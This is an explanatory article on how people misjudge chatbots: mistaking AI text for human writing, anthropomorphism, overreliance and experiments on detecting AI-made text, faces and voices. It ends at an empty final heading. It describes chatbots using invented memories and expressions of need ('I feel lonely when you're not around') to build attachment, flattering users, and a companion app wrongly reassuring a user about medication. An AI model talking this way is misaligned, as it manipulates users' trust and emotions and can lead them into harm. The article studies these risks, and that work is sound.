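# Mistaking AI for Human and Trusting Chatbots Too Much: Risks of Interacting with Conversational AI

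## Three ways of misjudging conversational AI

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a system that responds to people in dialogue. Most chatbots today run on a large language model (LLM). Developers first train an LLM on large amounts of text to continue a passage, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The best-known chatbot is OpenAI's ChatGPT. People ask chatbots about tax forms, rashes, homework and divorces. They also come across chatbot output they didn't ask for in search results, product reviews and emails.

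People can misjudge who or what wrote a text, what kind of thing they are talking to, and how much to rely on a chatbot's answers. They can make each mistake in either direction. For example, a teacher can mistake a pupil's own essay for AI output, and a patient can ignore a correct warning because it came from a chatbot.

### How a chatbot produces its answers

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A long answer takes thousands of these steps. Predicting well requires much more than grammar, so in training the model also learns that Paris goes with France, how recipes are structured, and what a condolence letter sounds like.

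A model with only this training may continue a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into a chatbot with a second round of training. They train it on example conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully, have people or other models score its candidate answers, and adjust it towards the answers that scored well. The chatbot says "I" largely because the assistant in the examples does. The company can then set the chatbot's name and manner by placing written instructions before the conversation. Many current chatbots also search the web or write out lengthy working before they answer, which often makes the answers more accurate. They still generate the wording token by token, and they produce "I was worried about you" by the same process as "Paris is the capital of France".

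A chatbot's fluency is weak evidence that its answer is true, because it varies little with accuracy. A person bluffing about tax law tends to stumble or hedge, and listeners learn to notice this. A chatbot's prose gives them many fewer such cues. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that models produce fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, and cannot reliably express uncertainty. Readers then mistake fluency for reliability. Fluency is not a sign of error either, since chatbots answer many questions correctly.

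The question of whether fluency shows understanding is older than LLMs. Descartes held that only a thinking being could arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations that people respond to. In the imitation game, Alan Turing's proposal for testing machine intelligence, an interrogator exchanges text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For a long time neither idea met much of a practical challenge, because machines could not keep up a varied conversation. LLMs can, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that this breaks the practical link between good language and a mind. Coherent, responsive, emotional wording gives the impression of someone who understands and feels, an effect they call "linguistic pareidolia" and compare to seeing a face in a cloud. They argue that this impression can be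 much stronger than the evidence for it, not that it is always false, and that claims about reasoning, understanding or consciousness each need separate examination.

Readers can no longer assume that original, relevant writing must come from a person. Until a few years ago, no machine could produce a page of it on almost any subject, so readers could make that assumption without thinking about it.

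### Origin, nature and reliability

A couple choosing a holiday flat reads a review from a "mother of two" who praises the quiet street and the high chair. The mother does not exist, and the owner had a chatbot write the review. The couple is mistaken about the review's **origin**, meaning who or what made it. People can also be mistaken about the origin of a photograph or a voice on the telephone.

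A man who chats with a companion app every evening goes away for a weekend and feels guilty because the app's last message was that it would miss him. He knows the app is a program. His mistake, if it is one, is about the **nature** of what he is talking to. He has read a feeling into a sentence that is poor evidence of any feeling. Attributing human qualities to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism. Freire and colleagues distinguish this act by the user from human-like design, meaning the names, voices and emotional phrases that companies build in and that invite it. Ordinary grammar may also encourage anthropomorphism. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", an example that Freire and colleagues discuss, the verb presents the program as a speaker.

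A tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give her landlord, gets the answer "thirty days", and sends a letter giving that much. Her lease, which she never showed to the chatbot, requires sixty. She has misjudged the chatbot's **reliability**, or how far she should depend on it.

A person can make one of these mistakes without making the others. The tenant knew she was talking to a machine and didn't think it cared about her, but she still trusted it too much. Someone who mistakes a machine-written political post for a neighbour's may disbelieve every word of it. The man with the companion app may check his train times elsewhere because the app has been wrong about trains before. A remedy for one mistake can therefore fail to correct the others. For example, a "written by AI" label could have helped the couple but not the tenant, who already knew that a machine was answering her.

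One misjudgment can also lead to another. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how follow-up questions and expressions of empathy affect how competent and trustworthy a model seems, so a mistake about what a chatbot is would also lead people to misjudge how reliable it is. Emotional attachment could also lead people to rely on a chatbot for practical tasks, but they leave that relationship to future research.

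### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

People attributed minds to chatbots long before LLMs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by matching patterns. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, applied the rule for that keyword, and swapped the pronouns. A rule for sentences containing "I am" could turn "I am unhappy" into a question about how long the user had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase, such as an invitation to go on. In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. The role suited the program because a therapist can keep turning statements back into questions without knowing anything about the world.

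Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, began a conversation with it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists went further and thought such a program could grow into a nearly automatic form of therapy, a judgement about its reliability as well as its nature. These reactions disturbed Weizenbaum, and in a 1976 book he argued that computers should never make important decisions.

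Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" when people read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. How well the term fits LLMs is disputed. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that users soon lose the impression that ELIZA is a speaker, but that this impression survives with LLMs. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate over long conversations, and that even consistent performance does not prove the user's impression right, since better performance could equally strengthen the ELIZA effect. The second objection is stronger because it would hold even if developers fixed every lapse, but it does not show that LLMs lack understanding.

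### Trust and reliance

The secretary's request for privacy and the psychiatrists' hopes for automatic therapy are different responses, and researchers need separate terms for what people feel about a system and what they do with it.

**Trust** is the attitude of being willing to depend on a system, and researchers measure it with questions or games. **Reliance** is the act of using the system's output or handing it a task, and researchers measure it by watching behaviour. **Overreliance** means accepting wrong output or delegating what one should not delegate. A programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole in it has overrelied. On most views, a manager who lets a chatbot decide whom to dismiss has too. **Underreliance** means rejecting correct output or refusing help that would have improved the result. People may underrely because they overrate their own ability or because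 they saw the machine fail once. **Appropriate reliance** means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Suppose a translator asks a chatbot about ten difficult clauses in a contract, and eight of its suggestions are right. She overrelies twice if she accepts all ten and underrelies eight times if she rejects them all. Appropriate reliance would mean accepting the eight and overriding the two. No general level of trust will achieve this, because she needs some way of telling the good suggestions from the bad. But if she would have got only six clauses right alone, accepting everything still leaves her better off than working without help, so some overreliance can come with a good result overall.

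Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance both as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities and as accepting incorrect output, but these are not always the same. Someone who follows a source that is right 99 times in 100 can reasonably accept a wrong answer. Experiments mostly need the second meaning because researchers can score it. Both meanings are hard to apply to advice about a marriage or a career, where there are no established correct answers.

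Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from overdependence, a long-term pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. Someone can become overdependent on a chatbot even if it is nearly always right.

Trust and reliance often don't rise and fall together, because people have other reasons for relying on a system, such as saving time, lightening their workload, avoiding a risk, or seeing what it can do. An office worker might think that one in twenty machine-written summaries contains a mistake. Checking a summary takes her six minutes, and repairing an unnoticed mistake later takes about an hour. If she skips the checks, repairs take an average of three minutes per summary, so she skips them even though she doesn't much trust the summaries. If a mistake could hurt a patient, the same level of trust should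 lead her to check every one. People who doubt a chatbot may still follow it if they doubt themselves more, and tired people may accept an answer because they have no attention left to question it.

People can also trust a system without relying on it. A doctor may think highly of a system that hospital rules forbid her to use, and plenty of people would rather write their own letters even if they trust a chatbot to do it well. Researchers therefore cannot infer from low trust scores on a questionnaire that people check what they read, or from heavy use that they believe it.

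### How widely people use chatbots

By late 2026, a large part of the world's population could make these mistakes. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion active users by OpenAI's count, after adding 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). In the United States, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half use chatbots. Some 38% of employed adults use them at work, and one adult in ten uses them for emotional support. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), shows that 24% of adults use chatbots daily, including 4% who use them almost constantly. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, so more Americans read machine-written answers than use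 a chatbot. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents across nine countries had used generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025.

### What each kind of study can show

Figures like these show how many people are exposed, but little about how often those people misjudge conversational AI or why. Different methods answer different parts of these questions.

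Experiments can show causes. If researchers randomly assign half of their participants to a friendly chatbot and the other half to a neutral version, they can attribute a difference in behaviour to the friendliness. Tests of remedies often work the same way, but vary a label or warning instead of the friendliness. Experiments are somewhat artificial, because participants often work on set tasks for small payments and lose little if they answer wrongly. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

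Researchers can use usage logs, the stored records of real conversations, to estimate what share of conversations concern health or how often people confide in the system. But these logs record only the chat itself. A log would contain the tenant's question and the thirty-day answer, not whether she posted the letter. Heavy users also differ from light users to begin with, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which came first.

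Surveys show what people believe and what they say they do, but small changes in wording can affect the results. Gottfried and colleagues report that 44% of American adults now use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. The rise is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because the questions changed. The earlier surveys asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had "ever used" it, while the 2026 survey asked about several chatbots.

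A well-documented case proves that a harm is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs. Lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that an LLM had made up, so professionals can also trust chatbots too much. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and had three language models label each one, counting it as overreliance only where all three agreed. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of such incidents grew as AI spread, while their share of all reported incidents did not fall. The growth could come from more users, less careful users or more attentive reporters, and the database does not record people who relied on a chatbot and came to no harm.

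## How researchers classify and explain the risks

Researchers have to group harms before they can count incidents or compare remedies. Their classifications differ mainly in what they treat as the source of harm, which may be the way the chatbot talks, its designers' choices, the setting in which people use it, or the user's interpretation. The source they identify affects which remedies they favor, such as plainer chatbots if the problem is design, or teaching users how chatbots work if it is interpretation. A classification does not show how common or severe a risk is.

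### What each classification treats as the source of harm

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2022), an early and influential scheme, sorts the risks into six areas. One of these, "human-computer interaction harms", is specific to systems that talk with people. Weidinger and colleagues argue that because people mostly use natural language with one another, users may come to think of a fluent program as human-like, credit it with empathy, and depend on it where that is unsafe. Users may also tell it things they would otherwise keep private, or blame it for failures that are its developers' responsibility. The paper appeared five months before ChatGPT and listed overreliance as an "anticipated" risk. Overreliance has since been observed in cases such as the court brief with invented citations.

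*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The online version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. Domain 5 covers problems in the relationship between people and AI systems. Its subdomain 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers users who anthropomorphise, trust or rely on a system and so become dependent on it or expect the wrong things from it. Subdomain 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who hand key decisions to AI systems and systems whose decisions reduce people's control. Subdomain 5.1 combines beliefs, attitudes and acts, so it would include both the man who felt guilty about his companion app and the tenant who got her notice period wrong.

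The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", covers arrangements or interactions that lead people to anthropomorphise a system inappropriately, rely on it too much, become emotionally entangled with it, or show "algorithmic aversion", a form of underreliance. NIST is unusual in naming this last problem. A NIST footnote suggests that organisations could group Human-AI Configuration under "misuse by humans", but that category fits badly. A nurse who dismisses a correct alert on a busy ward is not misusing anything, and the hospital might solve the problem by changing when the alert appears.

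Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, trace harm to human-like design. The features they list include names, realistic voices, invented memories ("I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger") and expressions of need ("I feel lonely when you're not around"). They argue that such features do harm mainly through trust and emotional attachment. They worry about trust that comes from feeling close to a chatbot, but don't object to trust that matches its real ability. A user who feels close to a chatbot may give away private information, let it steer decisions, or follow bad advice in a crisis. Some users may feel betrayed when it stops making sense, and others may neglect themselves to look after its supposed needs. They also describe a future in which people prefer chatbots to one another, but call this risk hypothetical.

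However, developers do not choose every human-like feature. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of dialogues that developers commonly use for training. A fifth of these dialogues contained statements that would make a machine seem human-like, such as claims to have cried at a film. A model trained on them can learn to make similar statements.

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human, including claims to emotions, a body, a right to privacy and a relationship with the user. The researchers collected 395 system outputs from 50 news articles, social media posts and research papers, choosing outputs that someone had described as human-like or harmful. They stopped when new sources yielded no new types of expression.

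Some of these expressions would remain even if a developer tried to make a chatbot sound like a machine. A chatbot that says "I'm just a language model!" is denying that it is human, but the sentence can also suggest that it has thought about what it is. "Maybe" and "I don't know" can warn users not to rely on an answer, but they can also suggest a mind aware of its own limits. Developers may therefore have to accept slightly more anthropomorphism to reduce overreliance a little. DeVrio and colleagues did not measure how readers reacted or whether harm followed, and they deliberately sought out troubling cases, many of them from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Their list is most useful for deciding which wording to vary in experiments.

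Freire and colleagues describe twenty-one concerns about treating an AI system as if it had a human-like mind, and sort them into five groups by where each mainly applies. Epistemic risks concern what people believe, as when they mistake fluent output for expertise. Affective risks include attachment and misplaced empathy. Risks to human agency include losing skills and control over one's own decisions. Normative risks concern blame and moral status, as when a company blames its AI "agent" for its own failure. Societal and institutional risks include managers buying a system because they think it is creative, and political persuasion by bots that pass as people. The groups overlap. For example, a flattering chatbot can distort a user's beliefs and also weaken their control over a decision.

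The five schemes give anthropomorphism a clear place, but they do not agree about mistaken authorship.

| Scheme | Main source of harm | Mistaken authorship | Anthropomorphism | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Human-like dialogue | Malicious uses | Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction harms |
| Slattery and colleagues | Relationship between user and system | Disinformation (4.1) or fraud (4.3; 4.2 online) | Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) | 5.1; delegated decisions in 5.2 |
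| NIST | Arrangement of people and systems | Nearest place: Information Integrity | Human-AI Configuration | Human-AI Configuration |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Human-like design | No heading of its own | The link between design and harm | Overreliance, a near-term harm |
| Freire and colleagues | Unsupported human-like interpretation | Societal and institutional risks | All five groups | Mainly epistemic risks |

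The numbers in these schemes do not measure harm, though readers can easily think they do. In the count by Slattery and colleagues, subdomain 5.1 makes up 4% of the listed risks and appears in 32% of the documents. These figures show how often the documents discuss overreliance. Freire and colleagues draw their concerns as tiles of equal width and warn that the width does not represent prevalence or severity. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but largely leaves organisations to judge both.

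### What the schemes lose by splitting off authorship

Weidinger and colleagues' category of malicious uses includes synthetic text that readers cannot tell from human writing, along with disinformation, email scams and cheating in exams. Slattery and colleagues likewise put plagiarism and impersonation under fraud. This makes sense because a scammer who poses as someone's grandson is committing a crime, and the police and the banks can act against him regardless of how well his victim understands AI.

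But these headings describe what a sender did, and readers can be wrong about authorship even when the sender meant no harm. A widow may treasure a condolence letter without knowing that her friend had a chatbot write it, and the friend may have agreed with every word. The text may also be accurate. The invented review could be right about the holiday flat's quiet street and high chair, even though no mother of two ever stayed there. Mistaking human writing for AI output is even harder to classify. When the teacher makes this mistake about a pupil's own essay, there is no fraud or misinformation, and none of the five schemes has an obvious heading for it.

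The split also hides how a mistake about authorship can lead to the others. Readers who think a mother wrote the review will also assume that she remembers the flat and would be embarrassed to be caught lying. These assumptions are reasonable about a person, and they affect how much readers trust the review. A researcher who classifies the review as fraud is likely to study the owner's methods and may never ask which of these assumptions persuaded the couple.

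### One case in two schemes

Suppose a man has talked for months to a companion app called Rosa, which asks every morning how he slept. He asks it whether he can take ibuprofen daily with his blood-pressure tablets, and it tells him not to worry. He doesn't check with a pharmacist, and some weeks later a blood test shows kidney damage.

In the MIT repository, this case could go under 3.1, "false or misleading information", because the answer was wrong, or under 5.1, because the man relied on it. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, so the category would depend on who wrote up the case. They would code a doctor's complaint about bad medical advice under 3.1 and a psychologist's account of the man's attachment under 5.1. The repository also sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before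 or after release. Here the harm was unintentional and came after release, but the cause could be the app's answer, the man's decision or the company's choice to create Rosa.

Freire and colleagues would class the man's fondness for Rosa as an affective risk and his unchecked acceptance of the answer as an epistemic one, while the MIT repository combines the two in 5.1. The schemes differ more if he asks a nameless search box the same question and believes the same answer. His case would still belong in 5.1, because relying on a system is enough to qualify, but it would have no clear place among the concerns of Freire and colleagues, which all involve treating AI as human-like. Rosa's personality can therefore be incidental under the MIT repository, but it is the reason Freire and colleagues' scheme would include the case. Neither scheme can show whether her manner contributed to the injury,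 which would take an experiment.

### Why people anthropomorphise and defer

Psychologists have several explanations for behaviour like this man's, and the explanations lead to different predictions about Rosa and the search box.

People may respond socially to computers out of habit. As Akbulut and colleagues recount, Nass, Steuer and Tauber reported in 1994 that people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. Under this theory, called "computers are social actors", a social cue such as a voice triggers social behaviour without requiring any belief about the machine. Very slight cues may be enough. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, and the viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape.

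If this theory is right, telling users that they are talking to an AI should barely change how they treat it, and even people who build chatbots should respond to them socially. Gambino, Fox and Ratan challenged part of the theory in 2020, arguing that people adjust to each technology's human-like cues instead of applying one set of social habits to all of them. On their view, a warm chatbot should get a much more social response than a plain one. Under either version, a user may be polite to a chatbot without believing what it says.

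In 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a fuller account of why people anthropomorphize. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge first when something unfamiliar behaves a little like a person. They also want to understand and predict what is around them, and they want company. Anthropomorphism should therefore be stronger when users know little about how chatbots work, when a chatbot behaves unpredictably, and when users are lonely. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment that fits the prediction about loneliness, in which participants who were made more aware of feeling lonely saw vaguely humanoid robots as more human-like.

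The evidence on technical knowledge is less clear. Freire and colleagues describe a study of students who took week-long programming workshops. Afterwards, the students felt closer to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, thought it more intelligent, and did not find it significantly less human-like. A week may be too short to change old assumptions, or such knowledge may matter less than the account implies.

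An evolutionary idea is one of the few here that apply directly to mistaking AI text for human writing. Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion, argues that people detect agents too readily because missing a real predator can be fatal, while mistaking a wind-blown bush for one does little harm. If the same bias affects reading, people should mistake machine-written text for human work more often than the reverse.

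Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight against other evidence, including what one can see for oneself. The machine does not have to seem human. The term comes from research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment, who may follow a wrong instruction or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. If automation bias explains the man's mistake, he would accept the same wrong answer whether it came from Rosa or the search box. Users would also be likely to overlook what a chatbot leaves out, and a system that is nearly always right would probably make them worse at catching its errors.

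People can also trust a system too little. In algorithmic aversion, they abandon a good system after seeing it fail. NIST lists both tendencies under Human-AI Configuration, but neither can hold in general, so researchers need to say when each occurs. One plausible factor is whether users find out about the errors. The man, for example, had no reason to doubt Rosa's answer until the blood test.

People may also defer to a chatbot simply because checking its answers takes effort, like the office worker who skipped her checks. Psychologists call handing part of a mental task to a tool "cognitive offloading", and it is often sensible, as when someone uses a calculator for long division. Freire and colleagues contrast it with "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI-generated answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the user's own judgement. If people defer to save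 effort, they should rely on a chatbot more when checking takes longer and less when mistakes have serious consequences, whatever they think of the chatbot.

People who save effort in this way may also lose skills they no longer practise. Freire and colleagues cite a road experiment in which drivers who followed spoken and on-screen directions were worse at orienting themselves and recognising the route than drivers who used paper maps. It is still unclear whether chatbots have a similar effect on writing or reasoning, and whether any such effect lasts.

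Several of these explanations could be partly true, but experiments can separate them. Researchers could give the same wrong answers to users of Rosa and users of the search box, and pay half of each group for accuracy. If Rosa's users accepted more wrong answers, that would support the social explanations. If payment made both groups more careful, effort would be part of the cause. If neither Rosa nor payment made a difference, automation bias would be the more likely explanation.

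A null result for Rosa would need careful interpretation, because different human-like impressions may have opposite effects. Freire and colleagues review a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. The study shows only a correlation, but the effects of Rosa's apparent medical knowledge and her apparent concern for the man's sleep could partly cancel each other out.

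### The dispute over mental language

These explanations do not settle whether users are wrong to anthropomorphize chatbots. Calling it an error assumes that words such as "knows", "thinks" and "wants" do not apply to chatbots, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

Some argue that mental terms mislead even as shorthand. "Hallucination", the usual term for invented output, may suggest that a program normally perceives the world and has briefly misperceived it. NIST uses "confabulation" instead, and other writers have proposed "mirage" or "bullshit", in the sense of talk without concern for truth. Kambhampati and colleagues object when researchers call the text a model writes before its answer "thoughts" or "reasoning". That text may not accurately record how the model reached the answer, and they argue that the label has led even experts to overestimate what models can do. Freire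 and colleagues review these objections and are sympathetic to them. They would replace "the AI system knows the answer" with a statement that its output contains the answer, but they accept mental terms as shorthand if the speaker makes clear how little the terms imply.

Long before LLMs, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of mental language. He argued for what he called the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this is the most effective way to predict what it will do. A person playing chess against a program does better by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by working through its code. The supposition is useful if it predicts the program's moves, and the player can make it without taking a view on whether the program has an inner life.

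Describing a chatbot in mental terms can even protect people from overreliance. If the tenant had thought "it believes I have an ordinary lease", she might have shown it her actual lease. But the intentional stance justifies such descriptions only when they predict well. The thought "it knows me, so it would warn me" is also in mental terms, but it could lead her to make another mistake.

Researchers who write about "sociomorphing" question the assumption that anyone who treats a machine socially must think of it as human. Freire and colleagues explain that the term means perceiving social abilities that a non-human thing really has. A dog owner, for example, can greet her dog without thinking of it as human. A chatbot does take turns, respond to what the user wrote and adjust its tone, so a user who thanks it may not be making a mistake. Researchers who count every "please" and "thank you"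 as anthropomorphism will overstate how common anthropomorphism is.

The dispute also depends on what meaning is. Bender and Koller imagine a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and then impersonates one of them. It can make small talk but fails when a good reply depends on things it has never observed. They conclude that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Other theorists hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, or from the inferences it supports, and a model could learn much of this from text.

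Experiments on the internal workings of models have made the simplest form of the sceptical view harder to defend. Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. Freire and colleagues fairly reply that such findings do not establish understanding in the human sense. They also point to brittle reasoning in LLMs, but that argument weakens as models improve.

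The case for attributing feelings to chatbots is much weaker than the case for attributing knowledge to them. In a survey of AI researchers that Freire and colleagues cite, the median respondent put the chance that any AI system had subjective experience at 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. A user therefore has better grounds for saying that a chatbot "knows" French grammar than for saying that it missed him over the weekend. But saying that it missed him is weak evidence that he mistakenly believes it has feelings, because people also call a car stubborn when it won't start. Canceling a trip so that the chatbot won't be lonely would be much stronger evidence.

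## Experiments on recognising AI-made text, images and voices

Researchers can usually establish whether a chatbot wrote a particular essay, so mistakes about authorship are fairly easy to score. In the standard experiment, researchers collect texts, pictures or recordings made by people, generate similar ones with an AI system, and ask participants to label each item "human" or "AI". Participants judge only the finished item and, unlike in a conversation, can't question its maker. Detection accuracy is the share of items they label correctly, and guessing gives about 50% if half the items come from AI.

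### Why accuracy alone can mislead

A participant who answers "human" every time scores 50% when half the items are AI-made and 80% when only one in five is, but can't tell AI items from human ones in either case. Researchers therefore need both the hit rate, which is the share of AI items that people label "AI", and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of human items that they label "AI". People can tell AI work from human work only if their hit rate is higher than their false-alarm rate.

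Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked four people who rarely or never used LLMs for writing to judge whether each of 60 articles was written by AI or a human. The participants could barely tell the difference. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen, turns the two rates into a measure of ability:

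d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who cannot tell the two apart has a d′ of 0, however often they answer "human". The four inexperienced readers had a d′ of about 0.1. A second formula, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures bias towards one answer and is positive when people lean towards "human".

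Such a lean towards answering "human" is common. In *DEDICAITE*, an experiment with texts by students and by ChatGPT, participants recognised 72% of the human texts but only 58% of ChatGPT's. These figures give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.2, which means participants had some ability to tell the texts apart and leaned mildly towards "human". A survey done before ChatGPT's release had a similar result. According to The Decoder, a team at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, surveyed 3,002 people in Germany, China and the United States between June and September 2022. Most of them took AI-made text, audio and images for human work, according to idw, a German science news service. They may have leaned towards "human", been unable to tell the difference, or both.

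### A review of 30 recent experiments

Ramos (2026) reviewed recent experiments in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* and concluded that people in general do not reliably beat chance at recognising AI-made content. Ramos searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for studies from 2025 and 2026 and found 22,541 records. Ramos screened them in order of relevance and stopped at 1,200 because the last 100 contained nothing eligible. After reading 44 papers in full, Ramos kept 30 that gave enough data to calculate how often people were right.

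In 17 of the 30 studies, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. In six studies, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could. In the other seven, they took no clear position. Some studies tested people in two settings, so Ramos had 34 estimates of accuracy. Only eight were clearly above 50% and one was clearly below, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval (the margin of error around the estimate) lay on that side of 50%.

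Ramos's method of calculating those intervals makes success harder to detect. It uses the number of judges as the sample size, as if each judge had labelled a single item. This is cautious, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, but it produces very wide intervals when there are few judges. If 20 people average 60%, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Twelve of the 30 studies had 21 judges or fewer. In one of them, by Goodman and colleagues, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy course tried to identify AI-written personal statements. They were 97% and 99% accurate, but two judges are too few for the result to count among the eight.

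An estimate can also be clearly above 50% but still too low to be useful. Barrington and colleagues, whose study of cloned voices is one of the eight, concluded that people are "poorly equipped" to identify such voices. The review therefore supports the claim that most people are unreliable judges, but not that they have no ability at all. In a typical result, 194 people identified the source of social media posts with 57% accuracy (Temple University, 2025).

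Some of Ramos's 34 estimates also measure different things. The lowest, 28%, comes from Alkhofi's study of 20 university English instructors who judged Arabic translations. It is a hit rate, the chance that an instructor would recognise a machine translation. An instructor who labelled 72% of the translations human at random would get the same score.

Ramos did not average the results because the studies differed too much in materials, participants and measures. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) also notes that earlier experiments differ in genre, language, model and almost everything else. Ramos acknowledges that Scopus may miss computer science conferences and preprints. The 30 studies do not include the work of Russell and colleagues, which reports some of the best human performance on record.

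All three estimates for voices were clearly above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. Ramos suggests that small oddities of timing and pitch may reveal a synthetic voice. But three studies are weak evidence that voices are easier to recognise. In *Human Detection of AI-Generated Faces and Voices is Not Domain-General*, a preregistered study (its plan was filed in advance), participants judged both faces and voices, and scored 65% for faces but only 54% for voices. The researchers found no sign of a general skill that helped with both. The difficulty probably depends more on the particular generator and recordings than on whether people are listening or looking.

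### Why readers and viewers go wrong

People often have definite but mistaken reasons for deciding whether something is AI-made. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) studied short self-descriptions of the kind people post on dating, job and holiday-rental sites. Participants were right 50–52% of the time, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. They tended to think a text was human if it used "I", contained contractions or mentioned family, but these features did not reliably separate the human texts from the AI ones.

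Many people shared the same wrong assumptions, so their mistakes were predictable. Jakesch and colleagues showed that AI text could be written to fit those assumptions and seem "more human than human". For example, a dishonest landlord could ask a chatbot to write in the first person and mention grandchildren. A real landlord who describes only the property might then seem less human than the invented one.

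The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study made other mistakes. They treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and flagged many sober articles by journalists because of their tone. They also expected human writers to make fewer grammatical errors than AI, but human writers make more. Lancaster University's *Text editions* warns that polish, repetition and formulaic structure can seem like signs of AI, but people also write that way, and a user can instruct a chatbot to avoid it.

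People trying to spot AI-made faces often look for faults that newer systems no longer produce. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Even the super-recognisers did only slightly better than chance, according to Neuroscience News' *Uncanny Average*. Many participants relied on signs such as distorted teeth or a messy background. The AI faces stood out more for being unusually symmetrical and average, which viewers can easily mistake for attractiveness.

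Whether a text is true can also affect who people think wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 504 participants rate fragments of news on two scales, one from human to machine and one from real to fake. Participants recognised AI-written falsehoods as machine-made 58.6% of the time, but truthful AI text 44.6% of the time. Loth and colleagues suggest that someone could use accurate AI articles to build a source's credibility before spreading false ones, though they did not test this.

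One possible explanation is that readers notice something wrong with a false story and assume a machine wrote it. If so, they would also attribute human-written falsehoods to AI more often, and the difference would reflect suspicion of the content rather than skill at recognising AI. Loth and colleagues did find that people who knew more about fake news were somewhat more inclined to suspect a machine (a correlation of 0.20) but hardly any more accurate.

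Haste may also contribute. Participants who took 34 seconds or less to judge a fragment were right about its origin 47.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for slower judgements. Loth and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. The slower participants may have been more careful in general, so forcing everyone to wait might not improve accuracy.

### People who can tell

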